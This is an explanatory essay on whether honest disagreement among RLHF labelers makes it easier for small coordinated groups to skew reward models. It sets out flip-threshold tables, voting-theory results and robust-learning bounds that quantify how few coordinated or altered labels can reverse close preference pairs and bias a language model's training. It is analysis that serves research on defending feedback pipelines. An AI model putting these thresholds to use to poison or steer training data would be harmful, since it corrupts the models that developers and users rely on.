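# Why disagreement among honest labelers can amplify coordinated manipulation of human feedback

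## How human judgments train a reward model, and how often honest labelers disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Labelers, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, compare responses and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the AI system to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Labelers often disagree, mostly for honest reasons. This disagreement may make it easier for a small organised group to steer the result, but that is an open question.

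In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One possible reply appeals to the user's faith. Another is secular and says that healing takes time. Suppose a developer asks 100 people to choose between them, and 94 answer honestly: 49 for the secular reply and 45 for the religious one. The other six have agreed to choose the religious reply whatever they think of it, so it wins 51 to 49. If the honest 94 had instead favored the secular reply 85 to 9, it would still have won, 85 to 15, despite the six coordinated votes.

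### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a second set. OpenAI trained a reward model on the preference pairs in these rankings. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt with a label marking the better one, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. In the last stage, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.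 This stage used the reward model's scores instead of human labels, so an error in the reward model can spread well beyond the pairs that people judged.

The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of a labeler preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference d between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

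The log-odds of preferring A, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the score difference d. A difference of 0 corresponds to an even split, 1 to a split of about 73/27, and 2 to about 88/12.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the collected labels as probable as possible. If a share p of labelers chose A, the average loss on that pair is −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P), where P is the model's predicted probability that A wins. This loss is smallest when P equals p, so a reward model that could set the scores for each pair freely would reproduce the vote shares. Real reward models cannot set scores freely because they use the same parameters for every prompt. Experiments with deliberately false labels are one way to find out how much this matters.

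The formula fits real votes fairly well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's reward models followed the formula closely when the training data covered only helpfulness, and were slightly under-confident when it also covered harmlessness. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Votes between unrelated models match the formula almost exactly. For votes between two versions or sizes of the same model, the log-odds rise about a quarter more steeply with the score difference than the formula predicts.

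Developers can also keep collecting feedback as they update a model. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and chatbots roughly once a week, then sent the new versions back to the crowdworkers for more comparisons. A company can collect similar data from the public when users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down or pick one of two drafts. These users become labelers without an interview or a contract.

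Developers still use human judgments in training, although they now use automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics and programming. Those checks cannot measure whether a story is engaging. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models available to do it.

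### Why honest labelers disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreements among labelers by cause, because each cause has a different remedy. Some labelers misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, which better training and quality control can help with. Some instructions are ambiguous, and a developer can rewrite them. Other labelers understand the task but hold different values, so the developer has to decide whose view should count.

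Error is easiest to see when people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a similar finding from four other language tasks, where annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time.

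More labels would average out such errors if they were random, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that they are. They argue that labelers sometimes have no view and answer only to complete the task, and sometimes make up a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. In the data they studied, the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, even though nobody had tried to manipulate the ratings.

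Better questions can reduce disagreement among labelers, up to a point. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), the same people judged the same material in two formats, rating single responses and comparing pairs. The items with strong disagreement were mostly different in the two formats. Whether a prompt is contested therefore depends partly on how the developer asks for judgments.

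The remaining disagreement is harder to remove. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined samples of contested pairs from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that underspecified prompts or matters of taste, such as length and complexity, influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Most of these disagreements are trivial, but labelers also split over whether a chatbot should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and whether it should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government.

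Research on hate speech suggests that people can read the same text with equal care and still disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions. On posts that split annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. This looks like a disagreement about when offensive language becomes hateful, although three annotators per post are too few to rule out carelessness in any given case.

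Ambiguity and differences in values also overlap. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of an instruction to prefer outputs that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but anyone who clarifies it must choose between rival ideas of freedom and equality. Training labelers to follow the clarified rule would raise the agreement rate without changing their own views.

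### How often they disagree

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test that the first had passed, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which does not directly measure how often crowdworkers agreed with each other.

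Later measurements of agreement vary with the task and with how ties are treated. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% on 300 sampled prompts. Dsouza and Kovatchev had students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data, and two students made the same choice 59% of the time, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either side. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Domain experts also disagree. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a fixed panel of them gave unanimous ratings to only about half of a set of chatbot responses.

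These numbers are too different from one another to show a trend, but they give no sign that disagreement has faded as models have improved. Bai and colleagues had a reason to expect it to grow, because their reward models predicted people's choices less accurately when both responses in a pair were good.

Published agreement rates can also overstate how much labelers agree if the pairs that divided them were removed first. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still lay far apart. For the older HelpSteer2, Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated 0.389 with every judgment included. The two datasets differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

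The choice of replies shown to labelers also hides some disagreement before anyone votes. If labelers see only secular replies to the grieving user, for example, they cannot reveal that they disagree about religion. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using replies written to express different values, and found that preferences varied widely in every country. They then examined the default responses of 21 language models. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four responses contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security.

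### What an average conceals

Suppose that on every pair a share p of honest labelers prefers one response. Two labelers picked at random both choose that response with probability p², and both choose the other with probability (1 − p)². Their expected agreement is therefore

p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this agreement rate equal to InstructGPT's 72.6% gives p of about 0.84. A handful of organised votes would rarely reverse an 84/16 split.

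The same average can also arise when disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs. Suppose labelers split 97/3 on half the pairs, which gives 94.2% agreement, and 57/43 on the other half, which gives 51.0%. The mean is again 72.6%, but on the second half the honest majority's margin over one half is only 7 percentage points, compared with 34 in the uniform case. The Bradley–Terry score difference on those pairs is about 0.28, compared with 1.66 in the uniform case.

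Real data are uneven in a similar way, though less neatly. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% where the researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other, so some of the disagreement on hard pairs was removable. For most datasets, nobody can tell which pairs are close. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list a single annotator per prompt for both Anthropic's data and PRISM, an earlier dataset built to capture diverse opinions. Their own dataset includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, but even ten votes are too few to reliably distinguish a 57/43 split from a 65/35 split.

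A close split may come from two firm camps or from many people with weak preferences. The agreement formula also applies to one person answering twice, and the 68.0% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is what we would see if each person picked their preferred side 80% of the time. The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues also suggests that two camps are not the general rule. In each country, the scores formed a single hump around the balanced position, with substantial numbers of people far from it in every direction. These views were heterogeneous but not polarized, meaning they varied widely without clustering into opposed groups.

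Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models often favoured one response about as strongly when labelers were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the training data included every individual label instead of only the majority's choice.

### Who counts as a manipulator

A coordinated group is a set of labelers who follow a common plan to shift the result, and the plan differs from group to group. The group's size, α, is its share of all labelers or labels. In the case of the grieving user, α was 0.06.

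A saboteur wants a worse model and marks the inferior response as the better one, whereas members of a lobby exaggerate a sincere preference. If they mildly prefer religious replies, for example, they report a strong preference, or choose the religious reply even when they can see that it is the poorer answer. Some collection rules favour this exaggeration. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the labeler expressed more than the weakest available preference, and they weighted all the kept comparisons equally. These rules could discard an honest "slightly better" but count an exaggerated preference in full.

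Labelers can vote alike without coordinating. Members of one congregation may all choose the religious reply because each likes it better. They have no plan and misreport nothing, so they are honest labelers, even if their labels are identical to the lobby's. Dishonest labelers don't always coordinate either. Xu and Jurgens mention annotators who choose labels strategically to maximise their pay. Unless these annotators act together to move the result, their labels are just another source of error.

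Coordinated manipulation may require only a few people. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data, an average of about 4% each, so three of them acting together would have controlled about 12% of the labels. Anthropic invited its selected workers to a shared Slack channel, and OpenAI's contractors also had a chat room. Both companies used these channels for ordinary support, and neither company's paper reports any collusion.

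Opinions differ on how honest disagreement affects the risk of manipulation. One view is that it helps manipulators, because a few votes can overturn a close split and false labels are hard to distinguish from sincere dissent. Another is that it matters little compared with simpler factors, such as how many honest people rated a subject. Disagreement may even protect against manipulation if a developer accepts only responses that get good ratings from labelers who usually disagree with each other.

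## Why close splits let a small group change the result

A group that always votes the same way needs only enough votes to cancel the honest majority's lead. When honest labelers are closely split, that lead is small, so a small group can be enough. This is the simplest argument that disagreement helps manipulators, and it depends only on counting votes.

### The flip threshold

Suppose a share p of honest labelers prefers response A, with p above one half, and a coordinated group votes for B. If the group makes up a share α of all labelers, the honest ones make up 1 − α, and the votes divide as follows:

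A receives (1 − α)p

B receives (1 − α)(1 − p) + α

B wins when A's share falls below one half, which happens once

α > 1 − 1/(2p).

The right-hand side is the flip threshold. In the example of the grieving user, 49 of 94 honest labelers chose the secular reply, so p was about 0.52 and the threshold was about 4.1%. Four coordinated votes would have tied the vote and five would have reversed the result, so the group of six had one more member than it needed. The group would have needed 77 members to overturn the 85-to-9 majority.

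| Honest split | Share of all labels the group must exceed, if it adds labels | Added labels needed against 1,000 honest ones | Share of all labels an attacker must exceed, if it alters existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 3.8% | 41 | 2% |
| 55/45 | 9.1% | 101 | 5% |
| 60/40 | 16.7% | 201 | 10% |
| 75/25 | 33.3% | 501 | 25% |
| 95/5 | 47.4% | 901 | 45% |

When honest labelers are closely split, the group can change the result if its share of all labelers is slightly less than twice the honest majority's margin over one half. As the honest labelers approach unanimity, the share needed rises towards 50%, above which the group would outnumber them.

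Two datasets with the same 72.6% agreement rate can therefore differ greatly in how easily a group can manipulate them. If every pair splits 84/16, the threshold is 40.5%. If half the pairs split 97/3 and half split 57/43, the threshold is 48.5% for the lopsided pairs but only 12.3% for the close ones. A group supplying 13% of the labels would reverse no pairs in the first dataset and half of the pairs in the second. The group would not need to know which pairs were close, because it could vote according to its plan on every pair and still reverse the close ones.

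This calculation assumes that the reward model follows the majority of labels on a pair, or on a set of very similar pairs, which a real model may not do.

### Adding labels and altering them

An attacker who can change labels that honest people have already given needs fewer of them. Changing one label from A to B takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, which closes the gap by two. If the attacker changes a share α of all labels, A's share falls from p to p − α, and B wins once

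α > p − 1/2.

That is half the number of labels the attacker would have to add instead. The difference is smaller as a share of the final dataset, because added labels also enlarge the total. Altering labels requires access to the stored data, which an insider or an intruder might have but an ordinary user would not. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) makes the same distinction between bribery, which changes existing votes, and control by adding votes, which is equivalent to one person voting under several names.

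It also matters whom the group recruits. Members who would have labeled the pair anyway, and would have chosen B, add nothing to B's total by coordinating. When everyone has one equal vote between two options, nobody gains by misreporting a preference, which is why Durand (2025) sets the manipulability of a two-candidate plurality vote at zero in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*. A religious lobby therefore needs people who think the secular reply is better but vote against it, or people who would not otherwise have voted. A campaign can recruit the second kind without asking anyone to lie, because it only has to persuade supporters to vote.

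Reversing one close split may do little harm, since at 52/48 it leaves 52% of honest labelers with the response they liked less, instead of 48%. Close splits are also of little use to a saboteur who wants bad answers to win, because honest labelers seldom divide evenly over a plainly bad answer. A lobby can do more harm by tipping every close pair about a subject such as religion in the same direction. The small errors then add up to a consistent lean on a subject where the population has none.

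### Chance and the size of the lead

The flip threshold is calculated for a fixed honest split. In practice, the labelers are a sample, so their votes vary by chance even when the underlying preferences are perfectly balanced.

Suppose 10,000 honest voters each choose A or B as if by tossing a fair coin. A's lead over B averages zero, with a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100 votes. If a bloc of 100 also votes for B, B fails to win only when A's lead among the honest voters is at least 100, which is one standard deviation above the average. That happens about 16% of the time, so B wins about 84% of the time. With a bloc of 200, B wins about 98% of the time. B would have won about half the time without a bloc, so the bloc of 100 changes the result about 34% of the time and the bloc of 200 about 48%.

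If each honest voter instead has a 55% chance of choosing A, the lead averages 1,000 votes and still varies by only about 100. A bloc of 200 has practically no chance of winning. A bloc of 1,000 wins about half the time, and one of 1,200 about 98% of the time.

The next table shows roughly how large a bloc must be to win 84% of the time. The percentages in the table are shares of all votes, including the bloc's own.

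| Honest voters | Evenly divided | Leaning 55/45 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (9.1%) | 20 (16.7%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1.0%) | 1,100 (9.9%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 101,000 (9.2%) |

Collecting more honest votes always increases the number of people the bloc must recruit. The share of voters it needs stays near the flip threshold if honest voters lean even slightly to one side, but keeps falling if they are evenly divided. Among a million evenly divided voters, one in a thousand is enough.

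How close a split must be for a small group to change the result depends on the number of voters. The honest majority's lead stands out from chance only when its share exceeds one half by more than about 1/(2√n), where n is the number of honest voters. That is five percentage points with 100 voters and half a point with 10,000. A 55/45 preference is therefore close to a toss-up in a small panel but a safe majority in a large one.

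### From Penrose to a general theorem

The square-root pattern goes back to Lionel Penrose's 1946 paper *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting*. Penrose asked how often a single voter tips a yes-or-no decision if everyone else votes independently, with equal chances of either answer. The probability falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of other voters. It is about 0.8% with 10,000 other voters and about 0.08% with a million, so a hundredfold increase in the electorate cuts one voter's influence only tenfold.

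Computer scientists returned to the question for a different reason. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem had shown that almost any rule for choosing among three or more options sometimes rewards a false vote, and some researchers hoped that working out the right false vote would be too hard in practice. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, showed that the size of the coalition usually settles the matter without any difficult computation. (With only two responses, there is nothing to compute, as the group simply marks B.)

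Their results cover scoring rules, under which each voter gives a fixed number of points to a first choice, a second choice and so on. Majority voting between two options is the simplest case. Their first theorem keeps the number of options fixed and assumes that honest people vote independently, though not necessarily with the same probabilities, and that each voter's relative scoring of any two options is at least a little uncertain. If the coalition grows more slowly than √N, where N is the number of honest voters, the probability that it can change the result falls to zero. The proof uses the central limit theorem to show that honest totals spread over a range of about √N, so they are seldom close enough for a smaller coalition to change the result.

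The companion theorem concerns coalitions that grow faster than √N but whose share of the electorate shrinks toward zero. It assumes that all honest votes come from the same probability distribution. If two or more options tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost certainly choose the winner from among them. But if a single option has the highest expected score, the coalition almost certainly cannot stop it from winning, because that option's lead grows in proportion to N and the coalition grows more slowly.

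Later summaries sometimes omit the case that matters most for the argument about disagreement, where one option already has a lead. For example, *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) reports that for a wide variety of vote distributions, coalitions larger than √N succeed with a probability approaching 1.

*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extended the analysis to nearly every voting rule in common use. The rules it covers turn each vote into a list of scores, add up the lists, and pick the winner from the order of the totals. Under certain assumptions about the votes, a coalition of order n^p among n voters, where the exponent p is below 1/2, has a chance of success at most of order n^(p − 1/2). For example, if the coalition grows as the fourth root of the number of voters, its chance of success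 shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/4), up to a constant factor.

Neither paper covered coalitions that stay in proportion to the square root itself. Walsh simulated these in elections with three candidates and weighted votes, in which each voter vetoed one candidate. The chance that a bloc of m people could elect a chosen candidate against n others fitted the curve

1 − (2/3)e^(−m/√n).

The formula gives about 33% with no bloc, about 75% with a bloc of √n, and about 91% with a bloc of 2√n. The curve had the same shape in larger elections, with no sudden jump at any size.

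Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that such a smooth rise is general. They considered coalitions of c√n people and asked what happens as c grows. Their theorems rest on four assumptions:

- The number of options is fixed.
- The rule treats all voters alike.
- Voters choose independently from the same distribution, in which every possible ranking has at least some minimum probability δ.
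- Every option wins with at least some minimum probability ε, however large the electorate.

Under these conditions, if c is large enough, a particular coalition can elect any option it wants with probability as close to 1 as desired. For the class of rules that Xia and Conitzer defined, the chance of any coalition of c√n voters changing the result is provably at most a constant times c, so it is negligible when c is small. Between these extremes, the probability rises smoothly with c, so no coalition size is perfectly safe and each additional member helps a little.

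The theorem shows how the required coalition scales, but its constants are far too large to use as estimates. For two evenly matched options and a 95% guarantee, the formula in the proof gives a c of about 115. With 10,000 voters, that requires a coalition of about 11,500, which is more than the whole electorate. The direct calculation above gives a bloc of only 200 a 98% chance of success.

### Where the theorem needs disagreement

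The fourth assumption brings in disagreement, because an option can keep a real chance of winning as the electorate grows only if honest voters are almost evenly divided between it and its strongest rival. With 10,000 honest voters and a 50.5/49.5 lean, the less popular option still wins roughly 15% of the time. At 55/45, it would have to overcome a lead of ten standard deviations, so it practically never wins.

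Mossel and colleagues use the assumption to exclude options whose chance of winning vanishes, and they note that electing one of those would take a coalition of size proportional to n. The square-root law therefore applies to evenly divided electorates. Once honest voters have a clear preference, the coalition needs a fixed fraction of the vote, which for two options is the flip threshold.

Xia gives the most general version of this division. For votes drawn independently from any single distribution, and for any set of permitted operations such as adding, deleting or changing votes, the number of operations an attacker needs almost always falls into one of four classes: zero, order √n, order n, or impossible with any number. The theorem does not establish how often each class occurs. For pairs of responses, that depends on how many pairs split labelers almost evenly, which is an empirical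 question.

Randomness in individual votes also gives some protection against very small groups. If 5,000 people always choose A and 5,000 always choose B, one extra voter decides the result every time. Procaccia and Rosenschein's condition that votes be uncertain rules out this case. If all 10,000 toss coins instead, one extra voter changes the result less than 1% of the time, because the lead is usually dozens of votes. On a fixed panel, two firm camps of equal size would therefore be easier to tip than the same number of undecided voters. This difference disappears if a developer draws new labelers at random from a population with two firm camps, because the split then varies from sample to sample, as it does with coin tosses.

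### When honest opinions move together

All of these results assume that honest voters decide independently. Labelers often don't, because they read the same instructions, hear the same news and may come from the same places. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* (Kirsch, 2006) examines how voting weights in the Council of the European Union should change when citizens' votes are correlated, since Penrose's answer relies on their independence.

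Correlation among honest votes usually makes a small bloc weaker. Suppose shared influences move the honest share for A from one question to the next, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 10,000 honest voters, the standard deviation of the lead rises from 100 votes to about 1,005. A bloc of 100 then gets the result it wants about 54% of the time instead of 84%, and a bloc of 200 about 58% instead of 98%. To reach 84%, the bloc needs about 1,000 members, roughly one for every ten honest voters. The square-root law no longer holds for a typical question because few questions are close enough.

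In this example, honest opinion is within one percentage point of an even split on about 16% of questions. A group that votes on thousands of questions will encounter many of these close splits, even though it would be unlikely to change the result on a single question chosen at random.

Correlation can also bring the totals closer together. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, studied the worst case. In this model, one adversary chooses each voter's probabilities from a permitted set, and the voters then choose independently. A second adversary sees the votes and changes up to a fraction ψ of them, making the votes depend on one another in the way most favorable to a coalition. Neither adversary belongs to the coalition.

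Xia proved that without the changes (ψ = 0), the chance of a successful coalition of up to B voters in an electorate of n is of order B/√n until it levels off. This holds for many common rules when the permitted opinions can average out to an even mixture of all rankings. Each additional member, up to about √n of them, therefore adds a probability of order 1/√n. With any ψ above zero, the chance no longer shrinks as the electorate grows, even for a single manipulator.

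If 10,000 voters are evenly divided and ψ is 1%, the adversary can change 100 votes, which moves the lead by 200. This is enough to reach a tie about 95% of the time, and one more voter can then decide the result. As Xia observes, the adversary in effect makes the changes that the coalition would otherwise have to make.

A clear honest majority survives even this manipulation. At 55/45, changing 100 votes only cuts the lead from about 1,000 to about 800. To produce a tie, the adversary would have to change about 500 votes, or 5%, which is exactly the threshold for altering labels. In the corresponding case of Xia's theorem, no permitted mixture of opinions comes within ψ of a tie, and the chance that a coalition of order √n succeeds remains exponentially small.

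Real labelers probably fall between these examples, but the theorems don't establish where. That depends largely on how a developer chooses what to label. If a developer sent out only pairs that the current reward model scores almost equally, it would be collecting close splits on purpose, and a bloc's chances would be much closer to those in the coin-tossing case. Xia also lists technical limits: every ranking must have a positive probability in each permitted distribution, and the constants in the bounds may grow exponentially with the number of options.

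### More options, smaller leads

So far, honest labelers have split their votes between two responses. When they choose one favorite from a longer list, even the most popular response may get few votes.

Suppose 1,000 honest labelers choose between two responses and split 550 to 450. A group backing the less popular one needs 101 votes. If the same labelers choose the best of ten, the favorite might get 145 votes and each of the others 95. A group backing any of the others now needs 51 votes, or 4.9% of the total. Even an eleventh response that no honest labeler chose could win with 146. In general, if the most popular option has a share s of the honest votes, a group can elect an option with no honest support at all once

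α > s/(1 + s).

When s is 5%, the threshold is 4.8%. The group can win even if no honest labeler likes its choice, as long as the honest labelers don't agree on an alternative. Organised voters exploited similarly scattered votes in nominations for the Hugo Awards, which are science-fiction prizes.

Durand calculated how much agreement plurality voting needs to be safe as the number of options m increases. In this model, each voter adopts a common ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. In a large electorate, the common favorite receives θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first-choice votes, while (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer any given rival to it. If all of them vote for that rival, they win whenever

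θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

The critical value is zero for two options, about 14% for three, 20% for four and 29% for ten, and it approaches one third as the number of options grows. As the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition can succeed tends to 1 below the critical value and to 0 above it. With more options, more voters must share the common ranking to protect its top option.

These coalitions include everyone who prefers the rival, about 36% of voters at the critical point with ten options. Durand's thresholds therefore support the claim that agreement protects against manipulation, but they don't show that a few per cent of voters could win. The thresholds also depend on the voting rule. With ten options, adding a runoff between the top two lowers the critical value from 29% to about 15%. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*,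 found thresholds of this kind for all the standard rules based on rankings. The model also predicted fairly well which rules would be more vulnerable in data from Netflix and FairVote, an American electoral reform organisation, and how the rules' order of vulnerability would change with the number of candidates.

*An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) simulated elections in which voters ranked the candidates and the count eliminated the weakest one at a time. With n honest voters and n candidates, a bloc of about √n people casting identical ballots could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. Without the bloc, a randomly chosen candidate among 64 would win about one election in 64.

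However, longer lists do not help every option equally. Xia also considered coalitions that try to elect the last-placed option under a scoring rule, which awards points by position. For a coalition of size B smaller than √n, the chance of success is of order (B/√n)^(m − 1), where m is the number of options. If B is a tenth of √n, this is of order one in a hundred for three options and one in ten thousand for five. The chance falls with each added option because the last-placed option has to overtake all the others at once. Pritchard and Wilson (2009) also found that scoring rules resist manipulation quite differently with five or six candidates than with three or four, so results from small examples may not carry over.

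In a preference pair, honest votes can only split between two responses. Longer lists still matter because they create more close pairs. Suppose labelers rank nine responses, as some of InstructGPT's did, and the Bradley–Terry scores are evenly spaced, with a difference of 2 between best and worst. Honest labelers would prefer the best to the worst by about 88 to 12, and a group would need 43% of the labels to reverse that pair. Adjacent responses would differ by only 0.25, so honest labelers would split about 56 to 44, and a group would need only about 11% of the labels to reverse the pair. Eight of the 36 pairs in the ranking would be that close.

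## Why honest dissent makes manipulators hard to identify

A developer who knew which six labelers had coordinated in the case of the grieving user could delete their votes and restore the secular reply's 49–45 win. But 45 honest people also chose the religious reply, and on that pair their labels are identical to the group's. If all 94 honest labelers had chosen the secular reply, the group's six votes would have been the only dissent, and the developer would have known which labels to investigate. Disagreement may therefore help manipulators in a second way, by making false labels harder to distinguish from sincere ones.

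### Two explanations for the same ratings

Suppose 95 labelers rate a reply 4 on a numerical scale and five rate it 9. The developer wants the average honest rating and knows that up to five labelers may be coordinating. If the five ratings of 9 are false, the honest average is 4. But the 9s may be sincere and five of the 4s false, in which case the honest ratings are 90 4s and five 9s, with an average of about 4.26. Both explanations produce the same 100 ratings, so the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which is right. The safest estimate is halfway between the two averages, which is wrong by about 0.13 either way.

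The general version puts a share 1 − α of the reports at 0 and a share α at x. If the reports at x are false, the honest average is 0. If they are honest and an equal number of the reports at 0 are false, the honest average is αx/(1 − α), and the standard deviation of the honest reports is

σ = x√(α(1 − 2α)) / (1 − α).

Writing the honest average in terms of σ instead of x gives σ√(α/(1 − 2α)). Any single estimate must miss by at least half of this in one of the two cases, so the error can reach

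(σ/2) · √(α/(1 − 2α)).

The error is proportional to σ, so doubling the disagreement among honest labelers doubles the damage. It falls more slowly than the size of the group:

| Coordinated share of labelers | Error that no method can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05σ |
| 5% | 0.12σ |
| 10% | 0.18σ |
| 20% | 0.29σ |
| 40% | 0.71σ |

This worst case requires an unusual pattern of honest opinion. At α = 5%, the sincere minority's ratings would have to differ from everyone else's by about 4.5 standard deviations, which many rating scales are too short to allow.

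In a vote between two responses, the religious reply won 51 to 49. If up to six of the 100 votes may be false, its honest support is between 45/94 and 51/94, or 48% to 54%. That range includes 50%, so the developer cannot be sure which reply honest people preferred. If the secular reply had won 85 to 15, its honest support would be between 84% and 90%, and the developer would know that honest people preferred it. The honest share is no harder to estimate after the close vote, because both ranges are equally wide.

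### From averages to trained models

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers cannot make large models both highly accurate and secure, partly because honest users differ so much. People usually label the same picture alike, but they complete phrases such as "vaccines are" in different ways, and would still differ however much text each supplied. This makes malicious users hard to tell apart from most genuine ones. The paper cites proofs that training can resist poisoning if most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution.

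The argument about training starts from averages. Each training step calculates a gradient for each user's data, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to fit that data better, and then averages the gradients. Computing an average is itself a simple learning problem, so a method that could secure every kind of learning against manipulation would also have to secure averages.

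For averages, El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the same reasoning as in the ratings example. Each of N users supplies a vector no longer than Δ, and f of them are malicious. If N − f vectors sit at one edge of the permitted range and f at the opposite edge, no method can guarantee an error below fΔ/(N − f). With 5% malicious users, this bound is about 0.05Δ. It is roughly proportional to the number of malicious users when they are a small share of the total. The measure of heterogeneity here is the largest possible distance instead of the standard deviation.

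The paper illustrates the bound with one malicious user in a thousand and a model with a trillion parameters. If Δ grows as the square root of the number of parameters, the squared error cannot fall below roughly a million. But spread evenly over a trillion components, this is an error of only about 0.001 in each, where honest values are around 1. The relative error is about one in a thousand for a model of any size, the same as the share of malicious users.

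### How much heterogeneity costs

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) later made these limits more exact. It studies a server that trains a model with n participants. Each participant holds its own data and sends gradients to the server, but f of them may send anything. A labeler with a personal record of past labels is similar to one of these participants.

They assume that the honest participants' gradients differ from their mean by an average squared distance of at most G² + B²g², where g is the length of the mean gradient. G captures the disagreement that remains even at the best model, where g is zero, and B captures how quickly disagreement grows further away from it. No algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient below

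(G²/4) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f).

When B is zero, this limit is the square of the formula for ratings, with G in place of σ and f/n in place of α. Existing methods come within a constant factor of it if there are few enough adversaries, so the limit is a fair guide to what a developer can achieve.

Heterogeneity also lowers the share of adversaries at which every guarantee fails. That share is 1/(2 + B²), so it falls from one half when B is 0 to one third when B is 1. In an experiment where each honest participant had images of only one handwritten digit, four standard defences all failed once adversaries exceeded a quarter of the participants. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), this happens because adversaries are indistinguishable from honest participants whose data are unusual.

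*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes real differences between participants from chance variation. Each participant calculates its gradient from a random sample of its data, so its updates vary even when its data do not. Averaging each participant's recent updates removes the lasting error caused by this chance variation. The error from real differences remains, and the paper proves that the algorithms it studies cannot avoid it. In labeling, the nearest counterpart to chance variation is the inconsistency of a person who gives different answers on different days. Collecting more answers from each person would average out that inconsistency, but would not reconcile people with different values.

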